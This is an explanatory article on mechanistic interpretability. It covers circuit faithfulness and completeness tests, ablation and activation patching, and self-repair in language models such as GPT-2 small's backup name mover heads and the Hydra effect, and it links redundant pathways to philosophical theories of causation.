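# Can one explanation be faithful to a computation with many redundant pathways?

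## Circuits, interventions and what makes an explanation faithful

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of artificial intelligence research, try to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. These parts form during training, without anyone designing them, as the network's weights, which may number in the billions, are adjusted until it performs well. Researchers typically identify a small set of parts and claim that they produce one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. People who work on AI safety want such findings because knowing how a model arrives at an output may help them predict or change what it does in untested situations.

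Networks often contain more than one route to the same output, so a researcher can remove a part that looked essential and see almost no change. An explanation that names only one route may describe that route correctly but still misrepresent the network. Whether it counts as faithful depends on how researchers define and test faithfulness.

### The residual stream

Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers, its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation in terms of a residual stream, a running total kept for each token position. The total starts as the embedding, and every layer adds its output to it. The stream carries information from earlier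 layers to later ones but does no processing of its own.

Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions: an attention pattern settles which tokens a head reads from, and a separate set of weights settles what it copies from them. MLP blocks (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) transform the contents of each position separately, using a layer of simple units called neurons. If x is the stream at the start of a layer with n heads, the layer computes

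x′ = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + hₙ(x)

x″ = x′ + m(x′)

where each h is a head and m is the MLP block. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the total into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token. (A normalisation step also rescales the stream before each reading, which makes the sums slightly less tidy in practice.)

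Because the outputs add up, researchers can measure a head's direct effect, which is how much it contributes to the logits apart from any influence it has through later components that read its output. The same design also allows redundancy. Two heads can write the same information to the stream, a later head can write only when an earlier one has not, or several components can each add a fraction of the total.

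### A sentence with two names

The field's standard worked example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. The main measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such prompts, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 on a single prompt means the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John".

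To explain this, Wang and colleagues treated the model as a graph. The nodes are components, and an edge joins two of them when one can read the other's output. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Theirs has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes, and its main path has three steps. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass this on, so that later heads pay less attention to "John". Name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The other classes include negative name mover heads, which lower the correct name's score, and backup name mover heads, which copy the name only when the regular name movers are missing.

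The circuit leaves out the MLP blocks by design. Wang and colleagues kept them running throughout, although the model fails at the task if all the blocks after the first layer are removed. So the circuit explains what the attention heads do when the MLP blocks are intact. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, use "circuit" for any sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance. They accept that the result then depends on how researchers draw the graph, select the edges and score the outcome.

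### Ablation and patching

Researchers find circuits by intervening on a network while it runs. They overwrite a component's activation (the numbers it outputs on a given input) and see how the logits change.

Ablation is meant to remove a component's contribution, and there are several kinds. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. This is simple but arbitrary, since later components may depend on a head's usual output as a kind of constant, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts, which erases whatever varies across those prompts and keeps whatever stays the same. The choice of reference prompts therefore matters a lot. Averaging over IOI prompts would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task, so Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts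 with three unrelated names instead. Resample ablation replaces the output with the component's activation from a different input.

Activation patching also copies activations from one input into a run on another, but with a pair of prompts chosen to differ in one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure. Take the Mary and John prompt as the clean one. For the corrupted one, let Mary do the giving, so that the right answer becomes "John". Run the model on both and save the activations. A third run then mixes the two, in one of two directions:

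- **Noising** copies a corrupted activation into the clean run. If the model stops preferring "Mary", the clean activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour.
- **Denoising** copies a clean activation into the corrupted run. If the model now prefers "Mary", that activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour.

Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. It would miss a component that signals that a name should come next but not which name, because that component would behave the same way on both. Heimersheim and Nanda still prefer prompt pairs to zero or mean ablation, because a pair lets researchers vary one thing while holding the rest fixed, and because the patched activations tend to stay closer to values that normally occur in the network.

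Noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose a component C is active only if A and B both are. Noising A breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it, because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of them, noising A changes nothing, because B still carries the clean signal, but denoising A restores the behaviour. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), Chen, Zhu and colleagues added a third arrangement, the ADDER gate, in which each input contributes a share of the total and both noising and denoising detect every input. They also observed that most methods for finding circuits rely on noising, which can miss inputs in the "A or B" case.

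Denoising can make a late component look more important than it is. The component's clean activation was computed from clean versions of everything before it, so restoring it can restore the behaviour even where earlier components did most of the computation. A successful patch shows that a set of components can shift the output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that researchers often call such a set "the" mechanism, which would also require the set to be necessary and unique.

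### Three tests for a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests that all use F(C), the average logit difference when only the circuit C runs normally and every head outside it is mean-ablated. For the whole model M, F(M) is 3.56.

Faithfulness requires the difference between the model's performance and the circuit's, |F(M) − F(C)|, to be small. For the IOI circuit the difference is 0.46, and the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

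**Completeness** requires the circuit C to keep behaving like the full model M when the same components are knocked out of both. For every subset K of the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small, where F measures task performance and C∖K means C with K knocked out. This test can detect redundant pathways that the circuit leaves out. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, in parallel and needs only one of them to succeed. C₁ alone passes the faithfulness test, but it fails the completeness test when K is all of C₁, because nothing remains of the explanation while the model can still perform the task using C₂.

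**Minimality** requires that each component v in the circuit have some subset K of the circuit for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. In the example, removing part of C₁ makes no difference while C₂ is intact but a large difference once K = C₂ is removed, so redundant parts can meet this criterion.

The IOI circuit did less well on completeness than on faithfulness. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. A greedy search, which built K one component at a time to make the gap as wide as possible, found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, most of the model's full score. Every component passed the minimality test, though some accounted for only about 1% of the original logit difference.

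A circuit can get a better faithfulness score while leaving out relevant heads. In the same paper, a cruder circuit without the backup and negative heads had a gap of only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, even though the researchers already knew that the missing heads affected the output or could take over from other heads.

The usage of "completeness" has since shifted, and the numbers in different papers are not always comparable. Many researchers now check completeness by removing the circuit from the model to see whether performance collapses. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) puts faithfulness and completeness on a common scale, on which a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that seemingly trivial changes to the ablation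 method can also change the scores considerably, and they concluded that the ablation partly determines the task a circuit has to perform. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that a circuit's apparent accuracy can rise by as much as 85 percentage points if the test keeps all the outgoing connections of the chosen components instead of only those the search selected. A figure like 87% therefore means little unless the reader knows the ablation method, the reference prompts and the measure used.

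### What "faithful" can mean

The term "faithful" was applied to explanations before research on circuits began. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) trace "faithful interpretability" to a 1985 paper. They define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and a plausible explanation as one that people find convincing. An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful, which may be the worst combination in a setting such as a courtroom. Jacovi and Goldberg find no agreed formal definition of faithfulness. They also argue against treating it as a yes-or-no matter, since every explanation simplifies the model and must therefore differ from it somewhere.

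Six years later, the definition of faithfulness was still unsettled. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) showed in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves choices open, and that each test is based on different choices. They studied explanations that pick out important parts of the input, but circuit research has the same problem, and there it helps to distinguish three meanings of faithfulness.

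*Behavioural faithfulness*, a term from *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), means that the circuit reproduces the model's output. The faithfulness test for the IOI circuit measures this. A high score is evidence for the circuit, but it comes from a network in which researchers have replaced the signals from most of the parts. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) warns that a circuit may score well because it happens to work with the replacement signals, even if the intact network does something else. The published IOI circuit scores 99% on that paper's measure of agreement with the full model on unseen prompts, but this does not settle whether the intact network works the same way.

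*Interventional faithfulness* also requires the explanation to respond to interventions as the model does. Suppose that, according to an explanation, the model stores "the repeated name" in certain activations. A researcher changes the repeated name in the explanation, makes the corresponding change to those activations, and compares the two outputs. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, describe the usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, which is 1 when every such change has the same effect on the explanation's output and the model's. They also found that incompatible explanations of one small network can all score 1. The completeness test is interventional too, since it compares the circuit with the model when both are damaged. The strength of the evidence from any of these tests depends on the interventions tried, so *Certified Interventional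 Fidelity* (2026) treats a change in the family of interventions as a change in the claim.

An explanation is *mechanistically faithful* if its account of the network's internals is true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call nearly the same property explanatory faithfulness and require the explanation's intermediate steps to match the model's, layer by layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same sorted list and you cannot tell from the list which one ran. His example is a network that computes absolute values. He trained a transcoder, a simplified stand-in that learns to predict a layer's output from its input, on data in which one input kept recurring. The transcoder developed a unit that recognised that input and produced its memorised answer. The original network had not memorised the answer, so anyone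 reading the transcoder would have inferred a mechanism that did not exist. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented in 2026, describes a related failure in a small logical model, where the transcoder replaced a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave matching behaviour.

### Three tiny networks

An explanation can be faithful in one of the three senses but not in another, even in networks small enough to check by hand. Each network below has an input x, which is either 0 or 1, two components, A1 and A2, and an output y.

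| Network | A1 | A2 | y | Values of A1, A2 and y when x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | x | x | min(1, A1 + A2) | 1, 1, 1 |
| Backup | x | x(1 − A1) | A1 + A2 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Shared | x/2 | x/2 | A1 + A2 | ½, ½, 1 |

When x is 0, every value in all three networks is 0. All three therefore compute y = x.

In Redundant, both components copy the input and the output is capped at 1, so two active components produce the same output as one. This is the "A or B" arrangement, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the same network to show that output tests cannot single out one circuit. In Backup, A2 reads both the input and A1. It becomes active only if x is 1 and A1 is 0, which happens only under intervention. In Shared, each component supplies half of the answer, as in an ADDER gate.

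Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness tacitly assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. These networks are a counterexample, because they produce the same output for every possible input but compute it differently.

Is "A1 computes y" a faithful explanation of any of these networks, and in which sense of "faithful"? In Redundant and Backup, A1 equals y on every input, though in Redundant A2 does too. In Shared, A1 is always half of y.

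## Self-repair: components that compensate when another is removed

The Backup network in the table above is a simplified version of self-repair, which researchers have found in real language models. When they ablate a component, later components often change what they write to the residual stream, which restores part of the lost effect. This makes ablation results hard to interpret, because a small drop in performance can mean either that the component did little or that something else made up for its loss. Self-repair also raises the question of whether an explanation of the undamaged model should include a component that takes over only after an ablation.

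### The backup name movers

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking their circuit. Each type of head in it had several copies, so to make sure they had missed none, they knocked out all three name mover heads at once. These heads do more than any others to write the right name to the output, yet the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they measured the direct effects of the remaining heads again, they found that heads that had contributed only slightly before the knockout were now the main contributors.

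They kept the eight heads with the largest effects that did not already belong to another class, and called them backup name movers. They acknowledge that the cut-off was arbitrary, and the group is mixed. Four of the heads behave much like ordinary name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one prefers the first mention of the subject, and one attends to the second mention. The negative name movers lowered the correct name's score less than before, and one began to raise it, so part of the recovery came from weaker suppression rather than from replacement heads.

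Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backups in this circuit compensate. On their prompts, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The backups' contribution grew as more name movers were removed. To test whether the backups cause the recovery, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backups at the outputs they had in the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, only about half of the 1.11 rise in the backups' direct contribution, presumably because other components adjust when the backups cannot.

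They also checked that the response depends on which heads are removed, not just on the amount of damage. Their method ranks heads by how much more each one matters once the name movers are gone, and it places a known backup above another head about 94% of the time. When they removed other sets of three heads, matched for damage and depth in the network, the figure dropped to about 40%, which is worse than chance.

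### The Hydra effect

Self-repair might have been specific to GPT-2 small. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for it in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family while the model recalled facts. They used 1,209 prompts from the Counterfact dataset, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". They used resample ablation on whole attention layers and whole MLP layers, one at a time, and tracked the logit of the token that the intact model had rated most likely.

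For most layers, ablation lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation removes the layer's own contribution and can also break whatever depends on it. After McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

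"The Hydra Effect" also reports a second response, in the late MLP layers. In the intact model, these layers lower the logit of the most likely token, which partly undoes what the attention layers wrote. When an attention layer that promotes the token is removed, they lower the logit less.

A toy model in the same paper shows why ablation alone cannot tell these responses apart. Let the output be y = x + f, where x is an early component that normally equals the input u, and f is a later component that can read both. Consider two possible versions of f:

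- **Erasure:** f = −x. The output is 0 whatever x is.
- **Self-repair:** f = 0 as long as x = u, and f = u otherwise. The output is u in the intact network and is still u when an ablation sets x to 0.

Setting x to zero doesn't change the output in either case. With erasure, the early component's contribution never reached the output, while with self-repair it did, and f replaces it when x is set to zero.

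In the real model, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where they were strongest. Later attention layers contributed more of the compensation when an early layer was ablated. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from MLP layers that had stopped erasing. On average, compensation was incomplete at every layer past the 13th. McGrath and colleagues admit that the name "Hydra" exaggerates the effect, because the mythical Hydra grew stronger after each cut.

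### Measuring repair head by head

A layer is a blunt unit, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text instead. Their main experiment used Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, and a million tokens of the Pile, its training data. For each head and each token they computed

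self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct next token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect on that logit.

Suppose that ablating a head lowers its direct effect by 2.0, but the logit falls by only 0.6. Then ΔDE is −2.0, Δlogit is −0.6, and self-repair is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4. Changes elsewhere compensated for 70% of the lost direct effect. If the logit had fallen by the full 2.0, self-repair would be zero. If it had fallen by 2.5, the result would be −0.5, which Rushing and Nanda count as breakage, meaning that later components depended on the head's output and did worse without it. Because the measure is a net figure, breakage in one place can hide repair in another.

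Each head matters on few tokens, so they averaged over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed repair, in models of several sizes and families. The repair was usually partial and varied enormously from token to token. Removing the same head might lower the logit by nearly the whole direct effect on one token and hardly at all on another. Sometimes removing a head raised the logit and improved the prediction, even though the head's direct effect had been positive. One head in the smaller Pythia-410M often had a sizeable direct effect, but across 5,000 tokens this effect showed no clear relation to the change in the logit when they ablated the head. Few individual cases may therefore be close to the 70% average.

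Rushing and Nanda do not think this ruins circuit research. A researcher looking for a circuit needs to know which components matter, not exactly how much, and components differ so much in importance that partial repair rarely changes the answer. But uneven repair can cause components of borderline importance to be misclassified, and repair can be complete on narrow sets of prompts.

### Rescaling by LayerNorm

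The simplest form of repair doesn't involve any component taking over. Before the model computes its logits, a normalisation step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's overall size. A head that strongly supports the right token usually points in the same direction as much of the rest of the stream. Ablating it makes the stream smaller, so the new factor S′ is smaller than S, and everything that remains gets larger. If nothing else responds, the change in the logit is

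Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

A slight rescaling can offset much of the loss from removing a head, because it acts on the whole logit and the head supplied only a small part of it. For example, if the logit is 15, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, the first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so the 2% rescaling repairs more than half of the loss.

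Rushing and Nanda checked which way the LayerNorm factor changed when they ablated a head in Pythia-160M, again on the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The factor shrank on 91% of them under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. They estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They had to cap each token's value between 0 and 100% to get that figure, and they offer it as a rough indication only. Elsewhere they give 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different fraction. They suggest avoiding zero ablation, or holding the LayerNorm factor fixed during ablation.

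When Gong and colleagues held the scaling fixed, the IOI backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance, so rescaling explains little of that case.

### Erasure and copy suppression

Much of the MLP response that McGrath and colleagues observed consists of later neurons subtracting less. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. Ablating the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, although the component's direct effect was x. The formula gives 0.7x of self-repair, but nothing has replaced the missing component. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

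Rushing and Nanda traced this repair to small sets of neurons. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most active repairing neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. These neurons differ between prompts, however. When they listed the ten strongest repairers on each token for a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron appeared on more than 16% of the lists. They also suspect that around 40% of the neurons in the final layer make small changes that largely cancel out, which means the effects of the strongest repairers can add up to more than the total repair. That makes it hard to assign anti-erasure a fixed share of the repair.

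Attention heads can do something similar. Callum McDougall and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Rushing and Nanda, found a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the logit of whatever token the model is about to predict, a behaviour they called copy suppression. When the heads that promote a name are removed, this head has less to suppress. This accounts for part of the backup behaviour in the IOI circuit.

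*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment that separates copy suppression from true backup. Retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, were removed from Pythia-410M one at a time. With each removal, the backup response grew and copy suppression weakened, almost vanishing by the tenth head. The next test left the retrieval heads in place and cut only their direct input to certain later heads. The copy-suppression heads still suppressed less, but the backup heads hardly responded. Copy suppression thus appears to depend directly on the retrieval heads' output, while the backup heads respond to something that reaches them indirectly.

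### Redistribution inside attention

Repair can also happen within a single attention head. A head scores each earlier position, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, so lowering one score raises the weights of the other positions. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) shows that when two positions carry the same information, this shift in weight can let one compensate for the other.

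Suppose the head gives three positions weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the positions hold the values 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. If a researcher ablates the first score, its weight moves to the second position and the output is still 1. Ablating only the second score also leaves the output at 1. Ablating both moves the weight to the third position, and the output drops to 0. A researcher who tested one score at a time would conclude that neither matters.

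Methods that use gradients, which estimate the effect of very small changes, have the same blind spot. Let sⱼ be the weight on position j, and suppose that every position with a substantial weight would affect the final logit equally, by an amount c per unit of weight. The gradient with respect to that position's score is then

sⱼ × [c(1 − sⱼ) − c × (sum of the other weights)]

The other weights add up to 1 − sⱼ, so the two terms cancel and the gradient is zero, however much the position contributes.

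To see whether this happens in practice, Edin and colleagues ablated the two largest scores in a set of attention patterns, first separately and then together. In Llama-3.2 1B on a fact-checking task, the joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects, and other models and tasks gave similar results. They measured the effects inside the attention step so that later components could not affect the measurements. The result shows that redistribution is common, but the experiment did not measure what share of all self-repair it accounts for. Rushing and Nanda's formula would not capture redistribution, because the head's output stays the same and neither term changes.

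To correct for self-repair, Edin and colleagues propose GIM, a method that computes the gradient as if the softmax spread its weights more evenly and holds the LayerNorm factor fixed. GIM identified influential parts of the input better than older methods in most of their comparisons across seven models, but the researchers could not show that correcting for self-repair was the reason.

### Was the response there all along?

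Neurons that erase and heads that suppress are already active before any ablation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that this is true of self-repair in general. An ordinary ablation compares the model only with and without a component, so it cannot distinguish a part that switches on when that component is removed from one that was always responding in proportion to its input.

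They therefore changed the signal by degrees. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false, and in each model one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these core neurons to a "dose" λ. At λ = +1 a neuron has its normal value, at −1 it has the value from a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 lies halfway between. They then measured how much each later unit r contributed to the correct verdict, and found that it roughly followed a straight line:

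E(λ) = own + γλ

Here γ is the slope and "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core neurons. An emergency switch's contribution would have stayed flat up to some threshold and then risen. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call units with a negative slope counterweights.

Suppose a counterweight has own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5. It contributes −1 in the intact model (λ = 1), working against the verdict, and +0.5 when the core signal is gone (λ = 0). The same rule produces both values, but an ablation study would report that a component that opposed the verdict had become a backup. Seven of the ten IOI heads that could be tested also followed a straight line, all with negative slopes. LayerNorm rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses audited on the true/false task, far below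 Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate for ordinary text.

This is good evidence against an emergency switch, at least on these tasks. But Ahmad and colleagues chose units that write words related to truth and falsity, and the linear relationship holds only within the signal's normal range. A negative slope also doesn't show that a unit was opposing anything beforehand. In the Backup network, when x is 1, A2 equals 1 − A1, which is a straight line with a negative slope, yet A2 contributes nothing until someone lowers A1. To tell a counterweight from a dormant backup, researchers have to measure what the unit contributes in the intact model.

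### Function or side effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 small had learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it does not rely on any one of them. The Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout and still repaired itself. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, though dropout may encourage it.

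It is unclear why models learn to compensate for an ablated layer, since nobody ablates layers in ordinary use and the capacity seems to waste parameters. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break components, a kind of "natural dropout" that would favour networks with backups, but they stress that this is conjecture.

Rushing and Nanda offer a different account, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, many layers do the same kind of work, using the residual stream as a current guess at the next token and adjusting it to reduce the remaining error. A later head that can copy the name would then do so only when no earlier head had, so it could act as a backup without having that as a special purpose.

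Some of their evidence fits. The backup heads began to copy names when they were given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Some heads also contribute less when their own output is added to their input, as if that output marked the job as done. Other evidence does not fit. Heads that detect repeated sequences or attend to the previous token do not seem to be repaired, and the S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit belong to a chain of distinct steps rather than a series of similar guesses.

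Much self-repair may also have no function. An ablation can put a network into a state that no input would produce, and training did not reward sensible responses there. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models were repairing themselves on purpose, but became more cautious after discovering the LayerNorm effect, which is a by-product of arithmetic. Counterweights may have a function other than repair. Wang and colleagues speculated that negative name movers hedge the model's predictions, which would reduce the penalty for confident mistakes during training. Recovery after ablation would then be a side effect.

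Unlike ablations, damaged inputs occur in ordinary use. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied how models handle them. They trained two small transformers without MLP blocks to continue arithmetic sequences, then replaced 10% to 90% of the numbers. They also tested five pretrained models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on questions with missing, replaced or misspelled words. The models often still gave the right answer.

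To trace the recovery, Garg and Beck patched activations from the undamaged input into the damaged run. In the first layer of the larger of the small models, patching a damaged position changed the answer's logit about 20 times as much as patching an undamaged one. A few layers later the undamaged positions mattered more, and towards the end nearly all of the effect came from patching the final position, where the model makes its prediction. The pretrained models showed a similar shift. Garg and Beck also disrupted four or more of the eight heads in a single layer of the small model by making them attend equally to every earlier position. Averaged over layers, accuracy stayed close to its usual level, so the recovery did not depend on one layer's heads.

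This shows that models have a useful ability to withstand damage, but not that self-repair after ablation is the same ability. Garg and Beck treat the two as related but distinct. A damaged sequence such as 2, 4, 0, 8, 10 still contains enough information to work out the next number, so a model can succeed using the intact numbers, without any component taking over from another. The study doesn't settle the question of dropout either. Garg and Beck call the small models' recovery spontaneous because those models saw only undamaged sequences in training, but the supplement lists a dropout rate of 0.1, so training did include random internal damage.

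### Does a backup belong in the explanation?

Edin and colleagues argue that a component deserves credit only if it was contributing before anyone intervened. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed him. Both soldiers are responsible, although removing one bullet would not have saved the prisoner. They contrast this with the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Even if he would have died of cancer had the assassination failed, cancer was not a cause of his actual death. By the same reasoning, a component that acts only after an ablation did not help produce the intact model's output.

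Gong and colleagues argue that a circuit should include the backups. As soon as someone disturbs the model, a circuit without them stops explaining it, and in their view a causal explanation should describe how the work is redistributed. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation and gradient as an irrelevant component, and no effect when ablated alone. Researchers can then tell the two apart only by removing the main component. When Gong and colleagues added the eight heads their method ranked highest to a circuit without backups, the gap between how the circuit and the model responded to losing the name movers shrank from 0.47 to 0.24.

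The disagreement is largely about what the explanation is for. Edin and colleagues want to know what produced an output, and Gong and colleagues want to know what would happen if part of the network failed. In the Backup network, A1 produces y on every normal run, while A2 stays at 0 and plays no part. If A1 were removed, y would still be produced because of A2 (philosophers call this preemption). An explanation that leaves out A2 can account for how y is produced on a normal run, but not for why y would still be produced without A1.

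So if a part takes over after an ablation, that alone doesn't show that it helps produce the behaviour in the intact model. A neuron that stops erasing looks like a backup in an ablation study, but in the intact model it lowers the right answer's score, and an explanation should include it as a part that does so. In the attention example, by contrast, the second position was already supplying half of the output before the first was ablated.

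The IOI backup heads are partly active even before any ablation. Gong and colleagues measured their combined direct contribution in the intact model at 0.57, compared with a total logit difference of 2.57. This contribution is a better reason to include them in an explanation than their behaviour after the name movers are removed. Rushing and Nanda also found that, on more general text, backup heads sometimes copy names in the intact model. An explanation limited to IOI prompts can treat them as minor contributors, but an explanation of how GPT-2 small copies names in general has to give them a larger part.

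## Redundant causes and the limits of removing one component at a time

Researchers ablate a component to learn what the network would have done without it. Philosophers have long used the same question to define causes, and they know cases where it gives the wrong answer. If two causes are each enough to produce an effect, removing either one alone changes nothing, so removing them one at a time reveals no cause. Two of the three tiny networks above, Redundant and Backup, have this problem for different reasons.

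### Lewis's account of causes

The best-known version of this idea is in the philosopher David Lewis's *Causation* (1973), which starts from David Hume's remark that without the cause, the effect would never have existed. Lewis used this to define causal dependence. If two events c and e both happened, e depends on c if e would not have happened without c. For Lewis, dependence is enough for causation but not necessary. An event c also causes e if a chain of dependence links them, for example if d depends on c and e depends on d.

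Lewis uses chains of dependence to handle preemption. Suppose c₁ causes e, and c₂ would have caused e if c₁ had not happened. Then e depends on neither of them, but Lewis counts c₁ as the cause because a chain runs from c₁ to e through some intermediate event d, while c₁ prevents any such chain from c₂. This requires e to depend on d. Lewis argued that it does, because without d, c₁ would still have happened and blocked c₂, but would have failed to cause d. One might object that without d, c₁ would have been absent too, in which case c₂ would have produced e and e would not depend on d.

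Lewis later revised the theory considerably because of doubts about its treatment of preemption, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*. In the 1973 paper, he set aside cases in which two factors have an equal claim to count as causes, writing in a footnote, "I lack firm naive opinions about them".

### Two rocks and a bottle

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock would break it. If both rocks hit at the same moment, this is called overdetermination, and it seems reasonable to call both throws causes. If Suzy's rock gets there first, it is called preemption, and by common sense, only Suzy's throw is a cause. In both cases, the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown.

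Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, deal with both cases by testing a cause while they hold other variables at chosen values. They describe a situation with a set of variables and an equation for each one, much as researchers describe a network as a graph of components. In their definition, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
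2. There are other variables, W, and values for them, w, such that (a) with W set to w, changing X removes the outcome, and (b) with X at its actual value, the outcome still occurs when any part of W is set to w, even if any of the remaining variables go back to their actual values.
3. X = x contains nothing superfluous.

Condition 2(a) uncovers a dependence hidden by redundancy. Condition 2(b) rules out test conditions that interfere with the process actually operating.

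When the rocks hit the bottle at the same time, a simple equation can model the case by saying that the bottle breaks if Suzy throws or Billy throws. If Billy's throw is set to 0, whether the bottle breaks depends on Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. By the same reasoning, Billy's throw is also a cause.

The simple equation wrongly gives the same answer when Suzy's rock arrives first. Halpern and Pearl therefore add two variables, one for whether each rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock has not already hit. Showing that Billy's throw is a cause would require setting Suzy's throw to 0. Condition 2(b) then requires the bottle to break even when "Billy's rock hits" is returned to its actual value of 0. With no throw from Suzy and no hit from Billy, the bottle does not break, so Billy's throw does not count as a cause. Halpern and Pearl conclude that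 a model can distinguish preemption from a tie only if it includes a variable whose value depends on which cause produced the effect.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposed a simpler rule that allows other variables to be held only at their actual values. In the preemption case, he holds "Billy's rock hits" at 0 and removes Suzy's throw. The bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. When the rocks hit together, holding Billy's throw at its actual value leaves the bottle broken whatever Suzy does. The cause is then the two throws together, and each is only part of a cause. A rival account in *What caused what?* (2017) treats either of two sufficient causes as the cause, without settling which. The accounts classify one of two sufficient causes differently, but none treats it as irrelevant, as a simple removal test would.

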